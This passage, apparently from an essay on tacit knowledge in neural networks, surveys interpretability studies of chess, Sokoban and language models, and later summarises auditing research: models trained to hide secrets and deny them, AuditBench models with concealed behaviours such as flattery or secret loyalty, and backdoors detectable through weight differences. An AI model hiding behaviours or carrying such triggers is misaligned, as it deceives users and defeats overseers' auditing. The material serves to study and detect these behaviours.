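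This fits Smith's suggestion that a collection of circuits might handle the knight without any of them containing a statement of the rule. A knight head's attention pattern consists of activations and shows where a knight on a given square could go. But the head uses the pattern to route information between squares, and the experiments don't show that any later part of the network uses the pattern itself as information about how knights move. In Cummins's terms, the heads seem to execute the rule without representing it. Davies would probably count them as several pieces of tacit knowledge, since no single head handles all knight moves.

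Leela's input already lists, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, so training only had to sort these moves by piece. Leela also computes part of each attention pattern with an extra component that reads the whole board, which makes the rule harder to read from the weights. The researchers identified the heads from their attention patterns instead.

They did not work out the full algorithm or test whether the network compares alternative lines of play. Diogo Cruz has since identified more heads involved in look-ahead (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025).

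### Correct moves that Leela doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network often solves a puzzle internally but then plays a different move. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and recorded which move the network then selected. Using the filters they had used to collect 23,601 solved puzzles, they found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer selected the right move but the full network did not.

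Look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. Probes could predict the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Zeroing the same attention entry in layer 12 further reduced the probability of the correct first move. In 63 per cent of cases, that move was still the network's top-ranked move after the last attention layer, so the final MLP must have displaced it. The forgotten solutions are a clear example of unexpressed knowledge. The evidence is stronger than for the language models' hidden facts because the interventions show that the network uses information that its output omits.

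The network's tendency to play safe, which displaces these moves, is a better candidate for tacit knowledge. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers compared the moves favoured at each layer, using a conventional chess program's formulas for king safety and threats, and found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play. They then shifted the activations in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered the solutions to 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

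The shift's effect doesn't show that any activation codes "play safe". The researchers calculated the direction from the gradient of the network's move preferences, so it would push those preferences the right way whether or not the network uses it to code anything. On a broader set of puzzles, the network with the same shift solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than remove an obstacle to moves the network had already found. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't know how the network implements its preference for safety. As with the program described as wanting its queen out early, the description helps to predict moves, but no one has yet found an internal state that matches it.

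### Plans on a Sokoban board

Researchers have got much further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019, researchers introduced DRC, a type of network for such tasks. It learns by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its actions will do, yet it solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move.

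Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to make predictions about each square. One predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off the square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe had only 160 weights and predicted far more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time.

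To test whether the network follows these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the network took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases when the route was the player's path, and in 56 to 81 per cent when it was a box's path. Random directions of similar size succeeded in at most 34 per cent of cases on average. The network therefore has an explicit plan, but the arrows don't show how it computes that plan.

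### How the weights extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of this question for another DRC network. The network's three layers run three times for every move. Each layer keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per board square.

Many of the network's 96 channels could be read without a probe. In 20 of them, a strong activation on a square means that the network plans to push a box from that square in a particular direction. Another ten do the same for the player's steps, and 29 combine several directions. Directly changing the box channels altered the next move as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for the directions that probes had found. For the player's steps, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that the probes had also given weight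 to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

Knowing what the channels represent made it possible to interpret the weights between them. A convolutional layer calculates the new number on each square from the old numbers on that square and its neighbours. It uses the same small table of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board.

A simplified example shows how a kernel can extend a path. Take a corridor of seven squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. Let R(s) be 1 if the plan is to push a box to the right from square s, and 0 otherwise. To reach the target, the box needs a push from each of squares 1 to 6. Suppose that each update is

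R′(s) = R(s−1) + R(s) + R(s+1) + E(s),

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. E(s) is a stop signal, −2 on the target and on the square behind the box, and 0 elsewhere. The layers that read the board first mark a push next to each end of the route, so the channel develops as follows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
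| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The term R(s−1) extends the plan forward, because a push to the right from square s−1 leaves the box on square s, where it can be pushed again. R(s+1) extends the plan backward, because a box can be pushed from square s+1 only after it has reached that square. The activations contain a growing list of pushes, but the rule that a push moves a box one square is in the kernel, in the choice of which neighbour gets a weight.

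The real network has several channels for each direction and more complicated updates, but Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic pattern in its weights. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn. These kernels have smaller weights than those for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

If a path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative activation there. The kernels that extended the path then carry the negative value back along it and erase the last few steps, so the network can take another route. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive in one level, the network drew its path straight through the wall. In tests on cases from 512 levels, the same change stopped the erasure in 85 per cent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 49 per cent in channels for the next few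 moves, where negative activations also have other functions.

When two routes lead to the same box, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until only one route remains active. Setting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both routes active.

The researchers also tested whether the network relies on the path channels to store its plan. Wiping the information those 59 channels had carried over from earlier moves reduced the number of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

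Their understanding of the kernels also let them repair a failure. On large boards the activations fade as a path grows, and the network couldn't solve a zigzag level larger than 15 × 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update the channels by 1.2 let it solve the level up to 25 × 25, and solve another level at 40 × 40. (The main text gives 1.4 as the factor for the 40 × 40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

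### A preference that nothing states

The Sokoban network normally takes the shorter of two routes, which makes sense because every step in training carried a small penalty. Each update extends a path by only about one square, and a shorter path is usually the first to connect a box to its target. That path then suppresses the others, so the network favors the shorter route without calculating and comparing lengths.

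Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation with routes of 7 and 13 squares. They started the network with all but two squares of each route already drawn in its activations. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route two, the network chose the shorter one.

"It prefers short routes" therefore accurately summarizes how the network usually plays, but the preference comes from the order in which paths are completed. This resembles Cummins's case of the program that reaches its queen too soon. The part of the network that predicts future reward may well estimate length by counting the active squares, so length could be explicit there, but that estimate doesn't determine which route the network takes.

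### How far this carries over to language models

In the Sokoban network, the plan is explicit and the planning procedure is in the weights. Dennett's regress argument already implied that some procedure must be tacit. The Sokoban studies show what is explicit and what is tacit in one trained network, and that researchers can read at least part of what is tacit. Researchers needed to analyze both weights and activations, because they could interpret the kernels only after learning from the activations what the channels represent.

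The boundary isn't completely certain. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 channels, and they can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. An unlabelled channel might also encode part of the procedure, though these channels seem to matter little for solving levels. Four more networks of the same design developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same inhibition between directions, so the main findings don't depend on one lucky training run.

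It is much less clear whether researchers could read a language model's procedures in this way. A Sokoban channel has the same layout as the board, so a weight on the square to the left has an obvious meaning once someone knows what the channel represents. A language model's residual stream has no such layout. Researchers usually have to learn a dictionary of features first, and most of the virtual weights between those features mean little. Jenner and colleagues say that even their results on Leela, a transformer, don't immediately support conclusions about language models.

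Unlike these networks, language models can also write out a plan or follow a planning method described in a prompt. Writing out a plan moves part of it from the activations into the text, and when the prompt describes the method, some of the procedure may be explicit too.

The closest parallel to the Sokoban routes is the planned rhymes that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. But as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, each graph explains only one prompt, whereas an explanation in terms of weights applies to every input. To explain rhyme planning as fully as the Sokoban routes, researchers would have to find the weights that turn the end of one line into candidate endings for the next, and show that editing those weights changes which ending the model chooses in poems they haven't yet examined.

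## Experiments that plant knowledge by training

The researchers who studied Sokoban had to work out what the network had learned before they could read its weights. Experimenters can skip that step by choosing what a model learns. They write the facts or examples, train a model on them, and score how much of the content each method recovers. They can also plant different rules in different models, so that a probe's label varies across models even if each model follows its own rule on every input.

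However, the experimenters know only what the training data contained, not how the model stored it. Two models can learn the same facts and store them differently.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work. They turned these attributes into six-sentence biographies and trained small language models on them from scratch, so no answer could have come from the internet. They then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same kind of question about the other half.

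When each person had one biography, with the sentences in a fixed order, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99 per cent accuracy, but it answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. It did best on dates of birth, which always came directly after the name, with 33 per cent correct. A model with 682 million weights that saw each biography 1,350 times did no better. Accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order.

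To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the last layer's activations at six points in each biography, each just before an attribute. The probes were linear apart from a small adjustment to the model's embedding table. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe for a person's employer scored about 2 per cent, roughly chance, until the token just before the employer's name, where it scored almost 100 per cent. In the model trained on five shuffled biographies, it scored 99.9 per cent at the earliest point, before any attribute had appeared.

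We learn little from the score of almost 100 per cent, because the unembedding is a linear reader of the last layer, so a linear probe should succeed there whenever the model predicts the next word correctly. The scores at earlier points are more informative. They suggest that the first model had linked the employer to the combination of name, birthday and degree in the preceding text, rather than to the name alone.

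The employer is potentially explicit in both models, but the name alone is enough to cue it in the model trained on shuffled biographies, while the model trained on single biographies needs most of the text. A researcher who probed the single-biography model at the name would find almost no trace of the employer, and could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was tacit or missing. Allen-Zhu and Li probed only the last layer, so an earlier layer might have encoded the employer and later layers dropped it. This is less likely, though, because fine-tuning all the weights also failed to make the employer available from the name.

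How a model stores knowledge also depends on what else it learns. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with varied biographies, accuracy rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent on the original people, whose own biographies hadn't changed.

Later work has qualified the conclusion that fine-tuning may never make facts learned word for word usable. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained existing language models to memorise invented pairs, such as a person and their mother, joined by a meaningless symbol. After 20 passes through the pairs, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights answered 36 per cent of ordinary questions about them. After one more pass of training on half of the pairs, using a single ordinary phrasing of the question, its accuracy on the other half reached 76 per cent. More memorisation beforehand improved the results. For pairs of books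 and authors, accuracy on new phrasings was 35 per cent with three passes of memorisation and 98 per cent with twenty. All eight models tested, with 1 to 14 billion weights, improved after the second stage of training.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues' models had already learned from a great deal of ordinary text, and each answer came right after the name and the symbol. In the single biographies, four other attributes came between the name and the employer. The symbol format is closer to that of the dates of birth, which were the easiest attribute for Allen-Zhu and Li's model. Both results fit the view that a model can use a fact learned by rote if it has learned to retrieve that fact from a cue that can appear in the question.

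### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a more basic restriction, that a cue rarely retrieves a fact if it came second in the training text. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The largest model produced the right description 50 per cent of the time when a question gave the name, but it never produced the right name when a question gave the description. The correct name was no more probable than a random one. With facts that put the description first, the model was right 96.7 per cent of the time in the trained direction and 0.1 per cent in reverse. Larger models, paraphrases and extra examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

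The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is less conclusive because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The reversal curse affects only what a model has stored in its weights. If the *prompt* contains "A is B", the model can easily answer the reverse question, because the statement produces activations that later steps can use in several ways. Training on the same statement seems to leave something closer to a habit of producing B when given A. If the weights held a record that a general process could look up from either A or B, the model could answer both questions. So B is potentially explicit, since it appears in the activations when A is the cue, but the link from A to B is not stored as a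 statement the model can consult.

The asymmetry follows from how these models learn. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that when a model learns by predicting the next token, "A is B" directly reinforces only the prediction of B from A. Other kinds of training can improve reversal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task, while Llama scored zero. GLM and Llama differ in other ways too, so a better comparison is within Llama, where a new fine-tuning method raised accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which also greatly improved performance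 on reversal tasks.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, located the missing reverse direction in the weights of a one-layer transformer. A single matrix, the product of the attention layer's output and value weights, turns a person and a relation into scores for the possible answers. After training on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the part of the matrix that maps wives to husbands favours the correct husband, but the part that maps husbands to wives gives every wife the same score. Anyone who reads the matrix can therefore tell, without querying the model, that it can't answer the reverse question in any phrasing it accepts.

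They also found that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" could restore the missing direction, although these sentences say nothing about who is married to whom. A simplified version with one couple shows why. Let the matrix have a column for each input (Alice, then Bob) and a row for each output in the same order. Training on the marriage sets the entry from Alice to Bob, which we can call 1. The entry from Bob to Alice, x, is free. Without and with the extra sentences, the matrices are

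[[0, x], [1, 0]] and [[1, x], [1, 1]].

Ma and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that, under certain assumptions, training favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For the matrix on the left, the norm is 1 + |x|, so training favours x = 0 and the reverse link stays empty. For the one on the right, it is √((1 − x)² + 4) when x is at most 1, and 1 + x when x is larger. It is smallest at x = 1, so a reverse link appears without any training on the reverse question. (The full model also includes the relations and the competing names.)

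The remedy only partly works in real language models. It raised accuracy on reverse questions from zero to about 50 per cent in a Llama model with a billion weights, fine-tuned on 100 invented couples. It did so only when the researchers rephrased the extra sentences into ones like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were one-token numbers but about 10 per cent for names of three tokens.

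A model that answers questions in both directions may not be drawing both answers from a single stored fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, using models that learn by filling in hidden words. On invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86.4 per cent of reverse questions correctly and Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0 per cent. These figures don't fairly compare training methods, because the models differ in size, design and earlier training. But each model's score fell to zero when its training never required it to predict the entity that the reverse question asks for.

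The researchers then compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse and found that the two stayed far apart. A linear probe also couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts, which in Gemma's case could be entirely unrelated. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry, though they acknowledge that the probe could have missed a nonlinear link. If they are right, the models have two pieces of knowledge by Davies's standard, although their behaviour suggests one.

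I think this evidence is suggestive but indirect. The researchers took the activations just before the model answered. The answer is B in one direction and A in the other, so the activations would probably differ even if the same weights had produced both. A more direct test would be to edit the weights behind one direction and check whether the other changes.

### Rules that no training example states

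The biographies and the reversal experiments used sentences that state each fact. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues planted facts that no single example stated, then asked models to put them into words. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Together, the distances implied that City 50337 was Paris. When asked which city it was, the models were right 56 per cent of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. The models could also often pick out a typical food of the place from among the foods of neighbouring countries.

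In another task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 arithmetic functions, each with a random six-letter name, by predicting outputs from inputs. One function divided its input by three and rounded down. The model could then write a correct definition of most of the simple functions, but it struggled with more complicated ones. To check that it wasn't just guessing common functions, the researchers measured how often it gave the same definition when asked about a different name. A model that always gave the same one of the 19 definitions, whatever the name, would score 1 in 19 on this baseline, and GPT-3.5 did much better than that.

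Models can sometimes state a rule that they learned only from its effects. This makes the rule potentially explicit, but leaves open how the model stores it during ordinary predictions. The simplest solution for the city may be for the name "City 50337" to activate the features that the model already has for Paris. The model could then work out the distance, the country and the food from what it knows about Paris, and the hidden content would be explicit whenever the prompt mentioned the city. A function's name could similarly activate features for "divide by three". Alternatively, the model could compute the function's outputs with one set of weights and describe the function with another. A model's description of a computation can differ from the computation itself, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the school method of addition but adds in a different way.

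In the task most relevant to tacit knowledge, each model was trained on short lists of inputs and outputs, and each list could come from either of two functions. The examples didn't name the functions or indicate that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned the predictions almost perfectly, but it did poorly at identifying the functions in a multiple-choice question, though still better than the baseline. This is how tacit knowledge would look from the outside, since the model follows a rule reliably but can hardly state it.

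A model that held the content explicitly but couldn't put it into words would look the same. Telling the two apart would have required examining the model's weights or activations, but Treutlein and colleagues had fine-tuned the model through OpenAI's commercial service, which provides neither. An open model trained on the same task would be a good place to compare the reading methods.

The researchers also put examples in the prompt instead of training on them. This worked less well than training on every task, whereas prompting works better in the case of the reversal curse. The comparison is uneven, because the prompts held at most 200 examples and training used thousands. Still, the poor results from prompting make it unlikely that the trained models recalled individual examples during the test and worked out the rule from them.

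### Habits that a model can describe

Betley and colleagues extended this approach from rules to habits in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour and found that the models could describe it, although no training example described it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and looked for the smallest internal change that produces the effect.

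They trained Gemma-2-9B to prefer risky gambles and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code. They also trained Gemma-2-27B to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it itself. In each case they compared a large change to the weights with a very small one. The small change adds to one weight matrix a matrix of rank one, which is the product of a column vector b and a row vector a. The layer's output for an input x becomes

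W·x + c·b·(a·x),

where c is a constant. The added part always points along b, and the number a·x determines how strong it is.

Bozoukov and colleagues then discarded the weight changes and added a single fixed vector to the original model's activations. They obtained one version of this vector by subtracting the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and finding the main direction of the differences. They obtained another directly by optimising it to produce the desired answers. The percentages of answers that reported the planted habit were:

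| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight change, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-one weight change, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Vector from activation differences | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Optimised vector | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

Scores within each column are directly comparable because they use the same model and questions, but differences between columns could come from the models. The tables have no scores for unchanged models, though a related test gives some idea of a baseline. When the researchers used the vector for one habit and asked about the other, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers reported the habit.

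In these experiments, a habit planted through examples alone was not tacit in any strong sense. A fixed vector is present in the activations on every input, so whatever it codes is always available. An ordinary probe would still miss the vector because it never varies. Finding it requires comparing the model with one that lacks it.

It is less clear what the vector represents. In one test question, the model had to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety. A vector that made the model favour anything to do with risk would produce "risk" without representing any fact about the model's own behaviour. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were almost perpendicular, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits self-knowledge. Calling the result "self-awareness" therefore claims more than the experiments showed.

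### Secrets and hidden behaviours

The models in those experiments reported their habits when asked. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made the task harder by training models to use certain knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, wrote replies that suited a female user but wouldn't say that the user was female. The researchers had another language model guess the secret and compared how much different techniques helped it. Some techniques used only the trained model's text, while others also used its internal states.

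The most effective techniques in all three settings used only text and were based on *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Training had taught the model to deny the secret when asked directly, but it had not removed the secret from other continuations. Because each technique had to help the same kind of auditor find the same secrets, the results show that examining a model's internals isn't always the best way to uncover its hidden knowledge.

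The experiment tests methods for overcoming concealment. It doesn't show that text-based methods can recover tacit knowledge, because a secret that appears in the model's output once someone supplies a few opening words is at least potentially explicit. The model may even have encoded "female user" in its activations while generating denials, in which case the secret was unexpressed, like the facts that probes found in ordinary language models. Recovering a rule that the model cannot put into words would be a different problem.

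*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator tries to discover the behaviour using a set of tools that researchers can change. Because the models and the investigator stay the same, researchers can fairly compare tools that read activations with tools that only converse with the model.

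Models whose behaviours were planted by training on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. Documents usually describe a behaviour in prose, while demonstrations only show it. The difference could arise because auditors mostly find content that a model can put into words, and demonstrations leave less of it. But demonstrations might also produce a subtler or less frequent behaviour, which would be harder to notice by any method. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that better training against confession made auditing harder, which could happen without any change in how the model stores the behaviour.

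### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Fine-tuning gives researchers two versions of a model that differ only in what the fine-tuning changed. They can compare the two versions' activations on the same text, or subtract one set of weights from the other. Minder and colleagues compare activations in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), whose title states the main finding. Two other papers use the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025) introduces a method that analyses weight differences to monitor and control fine-tuned models without access to their training data. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel and colleagues treat interpreting these differences as a task that can be learned.

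The rank-one change shows what each route can recover. Suppose a = (1, −1), b = (2, 3) and c = 1. For the input (3, 1), a·x is 2, so the layer's output changes by (4, 6). For (5, 1), it changes by (8, 12). The activation differences quickly reveal the direction b, and with enough varied inputs they would also reveal a. But for (2, 2) or (7, 7), a·x is zero and the two models have identical activations. An auditor who tested only inputs with equal entries would find no sign of the fine-tuning.

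The weight difference in this example is

[[2, −2], [3, −3]],

and it is the same whatever the test inputs are. An auditor can read from it both what the change adds and when it does so. This matters most for a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Activation differences may be close to zero on every text that lacks the trigger, while the weight difference contains the trigger's effect from the start.

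Weight differences have their own disadvantages. The vector a describes a pattern of activations, so a researcher still has to find which inputs produce that pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes many matrices, and the change to each is usually not rank-one. Activation differences on chosen text are easier to connect with words, because the researcher knows what the text was. The two methods therefore complement each other. The fairest comparison would give both to the same auditor, with the same models and base versions. Results from separate papers with different planted behaviours can't show which is better.

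### What planted knowledge can prove

Narrow fine-tuning probably makes both kinds of difference unusually easy to read. When every training example calls for the same behaviour, the model can reduce its error by shifting its activations in one direction regardless of the input, and nothing in the training data penalises that shift on unrelated text. The fixed vectors that Bozoukov and colleagues found are an extreme case. During pretraining, by contrast, a shift that helped with one rule but applied to every input would make millions of other predictions worse. A method that finds a planted habit in a narrowly fine-tuned model may be detecting the shift, so we can't infer from its success rate how well it would find an ordinary rule of grammar.

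Comparison with an earlier version also requires a version that differs only in lacking the knowledge being studied. Nobody has such a copy of a language model for subject–verb agreement. The network before pretraining lacks the rule along with everything else the model learned, so subtracting its weights would leave nearly all of the trained model still to explain.

The results on synthetic biographies transfer somewhat better. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier studies as evidence that small models trained on such data store and use knowledge much as large ones do. But the researchers made all the facts in their version of the data independent of each other to separate recall from reasoning. This helps in studying how models retrieve individual facts, but it makes the data poorly suited to studying rules, which are the better candidates for tacit knowledge.

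Most of the planted content that researchers have recovered was at least potentially explicit. The employer appeared in the activations once the biography reached the right point, the models could often name the hidden city, and they revealed the secrets after a suitable opening. These experiments are useful for showing which cues a method needs and how often it gives a false answer, but they don't test whether it can recover knowledge that no cue makes explicit.

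A better test would plant a rule through examples that never state it, in a model with enough capacity to represent it explicitly. The examples would have no label that the model could attach the rule to, as in the task with two unnamed functions, and would be mixed with other training data so that a constant shift wouldn't help. Researchers would test the model on new cases to check that it had learned the rule and not just the examples. The domain would also be small enough to run every input, as with the 10,000 addition problems. If no activation coded the rule on any input, researchers would have good reason to call it tacit within that domain. They could then train many such models with different rules and score how often each method identifies the right one.

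## Weight edits as a causal test of tacit knowledge

When researchers plant a rule through training examples, they don't know whether the model follows that rule or another one that fits the same examples. A similar difficulty arises for people. Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language, because they form sentences correctly without being able to state the rules. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, and asked what makes one set the rules a speaker actually follows if she hasn't represented any of them explicitly.

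Budding illustrates the problem with a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might use the ears, pointy for cats and floppy for dogs, or the pupils, slitted for cats and round for dogs. Its answer to a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which of these two rules it uses. But further tests of behaviour don't always help, since a table of stored prices could match the price network's output on every order.

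In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Martin Davies treats tacit knowledge as something between an explicit statement of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system tacitly knows a rule if the rule matches the causal structure behind the system's behaviour, and researchers can investigate that structure by intervening on it.

### Davies's three conditions

Budding explains Davies's conditions using an imaginary network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The *semantic description* condition requires the network's inputs and outputs to mean something, and text easily meets this requirement.

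Davies's main condition for tacit knowledge is *causal systematicity*. "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of" both call for the same fact. A network is causally systematic with respect to that pattern if a single mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, produces the answer "Paris" for all such prompts. A network that has memorised each prompt with its answer may give the same outputs, but it uses a separate process for each one, so by this condition it doesn't tacitly know where the tower is.

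The two networks respond differently to interventions. In the network with a common factor, changing that factor so that it leads to "Berlin" changes the answer to every prompt about the tower, whereas changing one process in the memorising network changes the answer to only one prompt. This answers Quine, because the networks have different causal structures even if their ordinary behaviour never differs.

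The result depends on which pattern one asks about. A network with one mechanism for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Sacré Coeur would be causally systematic for each landmark, but not for the wider pattern of landmarks in Paris.

The remaining condition, *syntactic structure* (unrelated to grammar here), requires all inputs that fall under a pattern to share some physical property that engages the common factor. For example, the same unit might be active whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower.

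Davies thought that networks with distributed representations do not meet this condition. In such a network, many units together represent each word, and their activity varies with context. For example, "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If there is no property that all the patterns share, nothing guarantees that they engage the same mechanism.

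### Budding's weaker condition

Budding replies that the inputs only need to be similar; they don't have to share an identical property. She argues that a language model's embedding layer maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby vectors, which then tend to go through the same later processing.

Transformers may come closer to Davies's original condition than her reply suggests, at least when prompts repeat the same name. The embedding table gives the token "coffee" the same vector in every sentence, apart from any positional information, and context changes that vector only in later layers. The weaker condition matters for those layers and for prompts that refer to the same thing in different words.

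But two inputs don't necessarily share a mechanism just because their vectors are close. The Eiffel Tower and the Sacré Coeur probably have fairly similar vectors too, and a model has to distinguish them if it is to place only the tower in Berlin. Whether similar inputs share a mechanism is an empirical question, and Budding uses weight edits to answer it.

Budding also distinguishes knowledge that is tacit for an observer from knowledge that is tacit in principle. Suppose researchers use interpretability tools to find the part of a network that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The rule was tacit for an observer because nobody could identify it without those tools. It would be tacit in principle only if no one could ever meaningfully describe the structure behind it. She adds that whether such a description is possible depends partly on the observer's concepts, since a technical vocabulary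 may capture a structure that everyday language can't.

Dennett's distinction depends on what the network itself can read, so the agreement rule remains tacit for the network however well researchers can describe it. Reading tacit knowledge from weights is therefore not a contradiction, though it would be if "tacit" meant "impossible to describe."

Some philosophers doubt that Davies's account describes *knowledge*. A speaker may follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it, and may use the rule only to form sentences, whereas she can use a belief for many purposes. Budding sets this dispute aside, but the range of uses matters when judging edited models.

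### Facts that share the same weights

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon challenged the idea of separate pieces of knowledge in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They trained a small network to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They argued that its weights store all the propositions together, so no part of the network holds a particular one. In their view, it therefore makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a given answer. But ordinary explanations of behaviour do make such distinctions. For example, a person may have two beliefs that would each lead her to the office, but go because of only one.

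Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994) with a network meant as a counterexample. They argued that one stored representation can be causally active while others that share its connections are not.

A two-by-two matrix shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer represents the Eiffel Tower as (1, 1) and the Brandenburg Gate as (1, −1). The first output is a score for "Paris", the second is a score for "Berlin", and the weights are

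W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

The Eiffel Tower then gives (2, 0) and the Brandenburg Gate gives (0, 2), with all four weights contributing to both answers. To move the tower to Berlin, we can add

[[−1, −1], [1, 1]],

which changes W to [[0, 0], [2, 0]]. The tower now gives (0, 2) and so does the gate, as before. The edit changed every weight but only one fact. Sharing weights is therefore compatible with separate causal roles, though no individual weight corresponds to either fact.

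When there are more facts than dimensions, an edit to one fact will generally disturb others. Suppose we add a third landmark with the vector (1, 0) and want to change only the Eiffel Tower's output. The other two vectors, (1, −1) and (1, 0), span the plane, so any change to the matrix that leaves both their outputs alone has to be zero. In such cases Ramsey, Stich and Garon's objection is partly right, and we have to measure how far a model's facts can be separated.

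### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find and change individual facts in real language models. They began with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all the activations.
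2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model probably loses the answer.
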